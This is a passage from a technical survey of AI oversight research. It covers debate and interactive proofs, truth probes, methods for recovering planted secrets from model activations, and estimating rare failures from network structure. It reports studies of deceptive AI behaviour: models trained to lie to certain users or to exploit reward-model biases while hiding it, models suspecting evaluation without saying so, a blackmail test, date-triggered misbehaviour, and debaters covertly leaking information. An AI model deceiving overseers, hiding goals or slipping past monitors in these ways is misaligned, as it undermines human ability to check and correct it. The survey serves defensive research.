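Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as an oracle. If a three-level argument has a ρ of at least 4 at every level and its bottom-level questions are all different, any method that gives the right verdict nine times in ten needs at least 52 judgements. An argument whose 1,000 steps must all hold needs hundreds of judgements, even if an honest challenger helps the judge. This limit is a precise version of what Barnes and Christiano found in practice. To get past it, researchers would have to assume something about how people make judgements, or find a way to use the challenger's own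 ability to solve the subproblems.

### Proofs without an honest opponent

Debate needs at least one debater with the ability and incentive to expose the other's lies. If two copies of an untrustworthy model cooperated, neither would expose the other's lies to the judge. Interactive proofs don't need such a debater, because the verifier questions a single untrusted prover. A theorem from the 1990s shows that a single prover can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer to a problem in PSPACE.

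The proof of that theorem requires the verifier to know the computation's complete mathematical description, and a computation that consults people has no such description. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, cite a proof that no efficient single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle, meaning an outside source of answers such as human judgment. If the result depends on each of a million unpredictable answers, the verifier has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore look for special cases in which a single-prover method does work.

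The first is a robust computation, whose output stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The prover lists every question the computation asks and the answer it receives. The verifier uses a conventional proof to check that this list leads to the claimed output, which requires reading only a few entries. It then puts a random sample of the questions to the real oracle. Suppose a task uses a million human judgements and tolerates errors in 1 percent of them. To reach a false result, the prover has to falsify more than 10,000 answers, and 500 random checks would catch at least one more than 99 percent of the time.

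The verifier's later questions may depend on earlier answers, so the prover could otherwise adjust its list as it learned what the verifier was checking. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover start by sending checksums, which are short summaries that limit how it can change the list later.

Their second special case is an oracle whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula that contains only small powers of its variables. Two different formulas of this kind agree at very few points, so the verifier can almost always detect a false one with a single query at a random point. A database can be put in this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement has any comparable structure.

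*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes proofs for robust computations more efficient by rewinding the AI model, which overseers could not do to a person. The overseers save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state, and ask a different question. The model cannot adapt its second answer to the first question, because the restored state contains no record of that question. It is as if the model had written down all its answers in advance, but it never has to send the full list.

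This replaces the cryptography that other efficient proofs use to hold a prover to its answers. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage partly because recent mathematical results found by AI, still under review, may undermine some cryptographic assumptions. They tested the method on computations that make up to 2<sup>26</sup> (about 67 million) calls to a simple handwritten-digit recognition program. The verifier made a median of about 76 calls. For the largest computation, it took an eighth of the time direct evaluation would have taken, excluding a preparation step done once per computation. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier does not rewind.

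### Fallible judges and debaters who have to learn

These theorems treat the human's answers as the standard of correctness. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions one AI model and sometimes makes mistakes while checking. Suppose each check lets a false claim through at most half the time and wrongly rejects a true one 2 percent of the time. If a claim must pass five checks, the person accepts a false claim at most about 3 percent of the time and a true one about 90 percent of the time. With ten checks, the person almost never accepts a false claim but rejects about 18 percent of true ones. Splitting a review into smaller checks therefore helps only if the checks become easy enough to offset the added chances for error.

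The proofs of debate's guarantees show that honest strategies win, but debaters still have to discover those strategies in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) considers debaters who do not know in advance how the judge decides. They see a series of questions and learn only the judge's verdict on each debate, not the true answer.

In this setting, Lechner and colleagues construct problems that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes but opposing debaters cannot learn at all. Cooperating debaters can choose the exchange that reveals the most about the judge, while opponents choose arguments to win.

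The results on faulty verdicts are more worrying. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the correct label after each guess, k wrong labels add only slightly more than k mistakes. With debate, a learner can master some problems after d mistakes if the judge never errs, but k wrong verdicts on those problems cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 10, 20 wrong verdicts could lead to on the order of 200 mistakes. These are worst cases, and natural problems may lead to fewer mistakes.

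Holland and colleagues use the doubly-efficient protocol for random oracles to show how a winning debater could convey unrelated information to the judge. The claimant's probabilities only have to be accurate within a tolerance, so the claimant can report every probability slightly too high if some unrelated hypothesis is true and slightly too low if it is false. Biases this small do not affect who wins. Each report reveals very little, but the total information grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

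They propose that the cross-examiner also look for errors that lean the same way over many rounds. This restricts the biases a debater can use but gives the verifier more work. Their theorem is about hidden information in the transcript and does not measure how far framing would change anyone's beliefs.

### When there is no agreed computation

To use these protocols, the parties have to agree on what would make an answer correct. In the single-prover proofs, they fix the entire computation in advance. In prover-estimator debate and in Li and colleagues' protocol, the prover can choose how to split a claim, but the judge must accept the rule that combines the parts. Every series of splits also has to end in a question a person can answer. The ledger and the contract meet these conditions easily.

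A trained network's knowledge may not meet the conditions of these theorems. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between what a model can know by reasoning step by step and what it knows by generalising from data, and they regard debate as a way to verify only the first kind. Lechner and colleagues argue that the second kind probably accounts for most of the advantage AI systems will have over people. No physical computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of the problems in these theorems, so a system that appears to solve them has probably learned something about the cases that arise in practice.

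Developers could use a proof to check the arithmetic of the network that learned to predict a machine's failure from a faint pattern in thousands of measurements. The proof would confirm that these measurements produce an output of 90 percent, which would rule out a false report of the network's output. It would not establish that the machine is likely to fail. Nor would it reveal any information in the network's internal calculations about which part is damaged, if that information isn't in the output.

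## Reading a model's knowledge from its internal states

Debate and interactive proofs test a system's claims, but researchers have also looked for the information inside the network. If the SmartVault's predictor calculates that a thief will take the diamond, that result must be somewhere in its activations. An overseer who could find and interpret it would not need the system to answer honestly. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about error-free training does not rule out this approach.

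### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple formula that classifies a model's activations. To build one that separates true statements from false ones, researchers take three steps:

1. They run the model on statements whose truth they know and record its activations at one layer and one position in the text. Each statement yields a list of several thousand numbers.
2. They fit a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.
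3. They apply the same weights to new statements, including ones they cannot check, and treat a high score as "true".

Fitting a probe takes little compute and leaves the model unchanged. The third step assumes that the direction still corresponds to truth on the new statements. Experimenters test this assumption with questions whose answers they know but withhold from the probe. They usually measure AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for one that does no better than chance, and near 0 for one that ranks the statements in reverse.

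### The first experiments

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations for both. They subtracted the average activation of each group, so that the probe could not simply detect the word "yes". The probe then gave the two versions probabilities of being true, p<sup>+</sup> and p<sup>−</sup>, and the fitting procedure minimised the average of

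(p<sup>+</sup> − (1 − p<sup>−</sup>))<sup>2</sup> + min(p<sup>+</sup>, p<sup>−</sup>)<sup>2</sup>.

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

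However, many features besides truth satisfy the formula. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve a perfect score. The probe only has to output 1 and 0 for the two possible answers when a question has the feature, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. Probes meant to detect whether a review was positive did no better than chance, and many sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

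A later experiment used labels, but only from situations in which the model was truthful. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. These models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepted a sum if its first digit was one too high, such as 25 + 31 = 66.

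The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering about 75 percent of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. A separate detector, fitted only to Alice's easy questions, could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. This detector showed when to distrust the model's answer, though it didn't provide the right one.

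Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues pointed out that the training data allow both outcomes, because the model's answers to Alice's prompts are also the correct ones.

### Truth or the expected answer

A probe can therefore fail in the same way as the SmartVault's reporter, by finding an internal prediction of what the overseer would say. For example, a network might have two relevant activations. The first is 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 2 if the overseer would call the statement true and −2 if she would call it false. On statements she judges correctly, the two activations have the same sign, so a probe could use either.

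Standard fitting methods favor small weights, so they rely more on larger signals. Here they would give the second number twice the weight of the first. If the overseer wrongly rejects a true statement, the probe's score is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so the probe rejects it too.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced this kind of failure in a real model. Each prompt said that an access flag was 0 or 1, and a user claiming to be an ally or a rival asked for its value. Jayabahu trained the language model Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, and it gave rivals the false answer every time. A probe fitted only on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts, an almost perfect reversal. The probe behaved as though it tracked the answer the model was trained to give each user.

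A probe fitted on labelled prompts of both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true value. Someone who had seen only the first result might have concluded that the model had stopped representing it.

Checking a probe on additional trusted cases may not reveal the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals and compared two probes. Both were perfect on new ally prompts, but on the same rival prompts one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

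The prompts stated the flag's value, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of the input rather than a conclusion the model had reached. It also had about twice as many training examples. A more basic problem is that this repair requires labelled examples of the model giving false answers, and an overseer can supply them only for lies she can detect. As with the SmartVault's reporter, a signal that tracks the best human judgement would fit those labels too.

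Evidence is mixed on whether one direction represents truth across different subjects:

- *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the directions for different tasks were mostly close to perpendicular, and that probes generally failed on new tasks.
- *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, than probes trained on MMLU itself.
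- *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on early layers could be nearly perfect on plain statements and still reverse true and false when a statement contained "not". Probes on middle layers did not have this problem.
- *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reported that probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the others but missed sycophantic lies. Training on every type at once produced a probe that did well on all of them.

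Even a probe that transfers well may not measure belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

Mallen and colleagues argue that a probe is useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, provided that it makes different mistakes. If human reviewers miss 20 percent of thefts and a probe independently misses 20 percent, only 4 percent go undetected. If the probe just reproduces the reviewers' judgments, it misses the same thefts they do, and the figure stays at 20 percent.

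Choosing the layer carefully also helps. Mallen and colleagues recommend the earliest layer at which a probe achieves at least 95 percent of its best advantage over chance, which an overseer can identify from trusted cases alone. Jayabahu's results give this some support, because in several models whose ally-only probes reversed at the final layer, the same kind of probe scored 1.000 at earlier layers. The pattern is encouraging, but it comes from small models on simple tasks and may not hold for a system that knows far more than its overseer.

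### Planting a secret and trying to recover it

A probe can detect only what its labels cover. To test more open-ended methods, researchers give a model a secret and see whether an investigator can recover it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one group of models to give hints about a word such as "gold" without stating it. Another model followed an encoded instruction in its prompt but never revealed it. Two more models tailored their advice to the user's gender but denied knowing it. The investigator, a smaller language model, had to guess the secret.

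The most effective methods were to begin a model's answer with words such as "My secret is", or to have the model write the user's side of the conversation. Neither requires looking inside the model. With these methods the investigator succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Methods that read activations improved on the investigator's unaided guesses but were less effective. Almost no method recovered the secret word when the prompts asked for it directly. Both kinds of method had recovered such a word in the group's smaller first test, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025).

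Much of what a network has learned is stored in its weights and appears in its activations only when the network uses it. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, in which case the activations may not contain the secret. An overseer who reads activations therefore still has to find a prompt that makes the model use the relevant knowledge.

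*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested a different method on the same kinds of secrets. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The researchers insert the activations into a prompt in place of ordinary words and add a question in plain English. They trained their oracles on about a million examples, including questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predictions of the words just before or after the recorded position. None of the training activations came from a model with a planted secret.

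The oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads internal states. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. On a fourth task, the investigator had to work out what kind of harmful advice a model had been fine-tuned to give. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind on three of the four tasks.

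These are real improvements, though an oracle that finds the right word 21 percent of the time is still usually wrong. Oracles also share a weakness with probes, because some of their training questions ask whether a statement is true, and people can supply the answers only where they know them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes concepts that are present in the activations from those the oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Oracles can also invent answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree often enough.

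### Descriptions that nobody has to label

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for correct answers. They train two copies of a model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Anthropic, where most of the researchers work, explains that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes. The researchers use the quality of the reconstruction instead. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

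In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, as with the phrase "the diamond remains safe" in the earlier example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. But the descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has read. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring positions are also more likely to be true.

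The researchers also audited a model with a planted objective. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had been trained on invented documents about 52 biases in the models that score AI answers, then trained further to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI investigator with access to the descriptions could identify this objective without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a fixed list of features, did not help the investigator do this. But the descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases the investigator found.

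Some of this success may come from what the copy that wrote the descriptions had already learned, rather than from the activations. The copy started with the suspect model's weights, so it had in effect been trained on the invented documents too. An overseer could also start with a copy of a real system's weights.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that needs neither labels nor a second model. Their "Jacobian lens" estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would change the final layer at the same position and all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The lens then scores every word in the model's vocabulary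 for an activation h:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

Here W is the model's own matrix for turning its final layer into word scores, norm rescales its input, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts separates what the model is generally disposed to output from what it outputs in a particular context.

When asked to count to five while introspecting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of its scoring models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model prone to writing malicious code. The standard comparison is the logit lens, which applies W directly to earlier layers. The new lens gives readable results in some layers where the logit lens does not, but roughly the first third of the network remains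 mostly unreadable.

With these representations removed, the model could still speak fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is encouraging for overseers worried about elaborate plans, because such plans may have to pass through a part of the network that people can read.

The lens is less helpful for the knowledge Christiano called inaccessible. Gurnee and colleagues report that most of the model's features lie outside the set the lens can read. A trained intuition about which machines will fail could influence the output without becoming something the model is ready to put into words. In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary.

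### Written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives overseers another, partial source of information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to suspect that it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, their descriptions of the model's activations indicated this suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in writing. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4 percent. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, however, the suspicion appeared more often in the text than in the descriptions, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 positions from each long response. Overseers can therefore learn things from written reasoning that they would miss by reading only the activations. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability,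 or how well overseers can follow a model's reasoning from what it writes, had decreased.

### Whether planted facts are a fair test

Planted facts may be easier to find than facts a model learns in the ordinary way. For an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models on little except their secrets. This biased the activations towards the secrets, so methods that read activations were unrealistically effective on the secret word. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. They caution that secrets arising in longer and more varied training may be spread more widely through a network. An overseer also may not know what kind of secret to look for, as their investigator did.

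Researchers need planted facts because they can't score a method without knowing the right answer. The tests are harder than ordinary cases in one respect, because the models have learned to conceal those facts.

Some evidence comes from facts that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The activation descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker early on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

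People could recognise that explanation as soon as they read it and confirm it against the data. The same is true of a secret word or a user's gender. None of these tests involves ontology mismatch, where the model's concepts correspond to nothing that people have a name for. In that case, a description in English might be fluent but wrong without anyone being able to tell.

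## Estimating rare behaviour from a model's structure

Probes and descriptions of activations cover only the inputs that someone runs through the model, and ordinary testing has the same limit. If developers test a system on one million randomly chosen tasks and it never fails, they can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in a million. This is because a system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)<sup>1,000,000</sup> chance of passing every task, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3 in a million. A system that failed at that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to 1 in a billion would take about three billion tasks without a failure.

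The bound also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves as its developers want until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but a capable model might notice that other details don't fit, and so keep behaving well.

ARC wants to estimate a network's failure rates by working out how its weights transform a whole range of inputs. One algorithm would find an explanation of the network's behaviour, and another would use it to calculate the estimate. The explanation could be as large as the network, but nobody would have to read it, which would avoid the problem of ontology mismatch.

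### Between proof and interpretation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network's parts produce its outputs, usually to give an account people can follow. Formal verification proves that a program meets a specification on every permitted input. No one could follow a full account of billions of weights, and ARC's researchers think proof is too strict a standard for large networks. They are instead looking for heuristic explanations, which a computer can process like a proof, but which may assume that two parts of a calculation are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

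Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near a large number N, roughly one number in ln N is prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is prime, there would be about N/(ln N)<sup>2</sup> pairs up to N, which grows without limit. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but mathematicians generally find a refined version of this argument convincing.

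Surprise accounting, an earlier ARC proposal for scoring such explanations, adds the surprise of the explanation itself to the surprise that remains after it. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on a side named in advance. Suppose a circuit answers "safe" for all 1,024 possible inputs. With each answer treated as a coin toss, the total surprise is 1,024 bits. One explanation is that the last step answers "safe" if either of two wires is on, and the second wire always carries the opposite of the first. If the second wire could equally well have started at any of 1,024 points in the circuit, this arrangement has a surprise of 10 bits. It makes every answer certain, so the total falls to 10 bits. A list of all the answers would itself have a surprise of 1,024 bits, so it would not reduce the total.

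Hilton recalls that ARC made some progress with bits of surprise but found it hard to say why an explanation needed that particular property. ARC's researchers now judge an explanation by how well it helps an algorithm estimate what the network will do.

### A network worked by hand

An invented network can show how an estimate from structure differs from a sampled one. It reads 21 switches, each on (1) or off (0) with equal chance, and opens a valve if its output is 1. Three neurons each read seven different switches and compute

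h = max(0, sum of the seven switches − 6),

which is 1 if all seven are on and 0 otherwise. The output is max(0, h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> + h<sub>3</sub> − 2), which is 1 only if all three neurons give 1.

A tester who tries 10,000 random settings has a 99.5 percent chance of never seeing the valve open, and would estimate the rate as zero. If the valve opened once, the estimate would be 1 in 10,000, about 210 times the true rate. Someone who reads the weights can see that each neuron gives 1 with a probability of 1/2<sup>7</sup>, or 1/128. The neurons share no switches, so they are independent, and the valve opens with a probability of exactly (1/128)<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 2,097,152.

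If the second neuron instead reads the same seven switches as the first, the valve opens far more often, and an estimate that assumes the neurons are independent is 128 times too low. Accounting for the shared switches makes the estimate exact again.

| Wiring | True rate | Chance that 10,000 trials show no opening | Estimate from structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate sets of switches | 1 in 2,097,152 | 99.5% | 1 in 2,097,152 |
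| First two neurons share a set | 1 in 16,384 | 54% | 1 in 2,097,152, or 1 in 16,384 after noticing the shared set |

Hilton describes a similar pattern in a language model, where three neurons each respond to a different detail of a document and the model misbehaves only if all three are active. An algorithm could find this pattern from the weights without finding a document that activates any of the neurons. But a large network has too many possible connections to check by hand, and overlooking one can make a dangerous model look safe.

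### Low probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this goal into a test problem called low probability estimation. Given a model M, a formally specified distribution D of inputs and a yes-or-no property C of the model's outputs, the task is to estimate

Pr<sub>x∼D</sub>[C(M(x)) = 1]

when this probability is too small to estimate by sampling.

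They used small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words. The rare event was that the model ranked one chosen token (a word or part of a word) above all others as the next one. For each model and kind of input, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method had a budget equivalent to 65,536 runs. They compared three approaches:

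- Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. An input that is 1,000 times likelier under the altered distribution counts for a thousandth as much. One version adjusts each token separately, and another replaces tokens one at a time and can find combinations that matter.
- Quadratic logit decomposition splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, presumes that they are independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This can turn 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion combinations.
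- A simple baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The bell curve did barely better than guessing a constant, which is roughly the best plain sampling could do for events this rare.

However, importance sampling only works if it can find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but anyone who treats the outputs as random can estimate that output's probability as 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>.

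Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, which is already standard practice. An estimate from the model's structure could guide training even if nobody had found a failure.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested these methods on the same models and inputs. They objected that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which no developer would have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events. Quadratic logit decomposition never returned zero, but it tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

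Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones, so that an event with a probability of 1 in a million might become six steps of 1 in 10. It had lower errors than quadratic logit decomposition on one measure that penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. On a second such measure, it did better on two models and tied on the third. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer it for that reason, even though it was less accurate on the balanced measures.

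Other researchers have applied sampling methods to richer behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to create unsafe versions of a model, sample harmful answers from them, and correct for the difference from the original model. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, while the same number of plain samples would have only about a 5 percent chance of including a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the highest risks in a small set of queries to the much larger number a system will receive in use. Both methods need some sign of the bad behaviour to start from.

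Every method also needs a formal definition of failure. Wu and Hilton suggest that "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. The overseer's limits still matter, because if the judge cannot recognise a failure, even a perfect estimate would be of how often the judge reports failure rather than how often the model fails.

### The matching sampling principle

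In 2025 the Alignment Research Center, in *Competing with sampling*, introduced a more general target, the matching sampling principle. Let M<sub>θ</sub> be a network with random parameters θ, and let T be the cost of running it once. If its output has a variance of about 1 over random inputs x, sampling takes about 1/ε<sup>2</sup> runs to estimate the average output with a mean squared error of ε<sup>2</sup>, at a total cost of T/ε<sup>2</sup>. The average-case principle is that for any architecture and any ε, there is a mechanistic estimator G that costs no more than this, up to a constant factor, and achieves

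E<sub>θ</sub>[(G(θ, ε) − E<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(x)])<sup>2</sup>] = O(ε<sup>2</sup>).

Training gives a network structure that random parameters lack. The estimator for a trained network therefore also receives an advice string π, which describes structure the estimator might otherwise miss, as with the shared switches.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a complete mathematical statement. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by an ARC researcher, gives the rule of thumb that an estimator may never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles behaviour it has examined.

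The overview gives the example of estimating the average score of the numbers from 1 to 2<sup>30</sup>, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose somebody tests 1,000 of the numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling would estimate the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from zero, because the +1s and −1s should balance, and uses each tested number to correct only that number's share of the total. Its estimate is 40/2<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.00000004. If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically around 0.00003 above or below zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer.

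Mathematicians have proved that the scores balance in the long run, but not that they are unrelated to one another. ARC holds that any relation between them would have a reason, and that an estimator given that reason as advice could correct its answer.

The principle has been proved in one family of cases. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Their algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It tracks the distribution's cumulants, which are its averages, its covariances and higher-order quantities that describe how far it departs from a bell curve.

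A single neuron shows the advantage. If its input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 100 samples would typically miss this by about 0.06.

The theorems cover networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, random weights and polynomial activation functions. The basic algorithm, like sampling, needs computation proportional to n<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> to reach an error of ε. A faster version needs computation proportional to n/ε<sup>2</sup> when ε is small enough, so its advantage grows with the network's width. In experiments at a width of 256, the faster version was about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight layers, its most detailed setting did worse than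 sampling.

The algorithm was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30 percent. It outperformed every alternative tested for probabilities down to about 1 in 50 million.

These results are strong for random networks, but safety depends on trained ones. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees weaken as training adds structure. They conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it is also given the history of how training selected the weights. Nobody has shown this for a language model or knows whether it holds even for very deep or narrow random networks.

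### The no-coincidence conjecture

A search for the advice can succeed only if the advice exists. ARC's informal no-coincidence principle, which takes its name from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, is that a sufficiently unlikely pattern always has a structural reason. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), ARC's Eric Neyman proposed a precise version for reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output.

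Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every circuit C with property P, there is some π, of a length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

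For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each of these has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 such outputs are expected. The chance that there are none is around 1 in 10<sup>445</sup>. If a circuit has the property anyway, the conjecture implies that there is a reason short enough to write down and quick enough to check. The second condition prevents V from accepting every circuit. V may still accept a few circuits that lack the property, so the advice can be weaker than a proof.

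The conjecture remains open. If P equalled NP, V could check the property directly and the conjecture would be true, so disproving it would also prove that P and NP differ. A proof of the conjecture would still leave ARC with much to do, because the conjecture does not cover how hard it is to find π.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

An explanation of why a system usually succeeds might also reveal when it succeeds for a different reason. On the SmartVault's trusted plans, the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is on its pedestal. If a new plan produced the same picture through tampering, this explanation would no longer account for it, and mechanistic anomaly detection would flag the plan. The method would not require the honest answers that ELK seeks or a translation of the model's concepts into human ones.

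However, a new cause may be harmless. Somebody might have moved the diamond to a better pedestal or cleaned the lens. A detector that flags every new mechanism would raise too many false alarms, and one that overlooks small changes could miss the theft. The ARC overview calls the hope sensible but reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

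### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical that its full plan could succeed. In posts from 2025, he questioned whether anyone could ever find heuristic explanations of a realistic model, since mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for centuries without creating a formal language for them. He worried more about facts that have no explanation inside the network.

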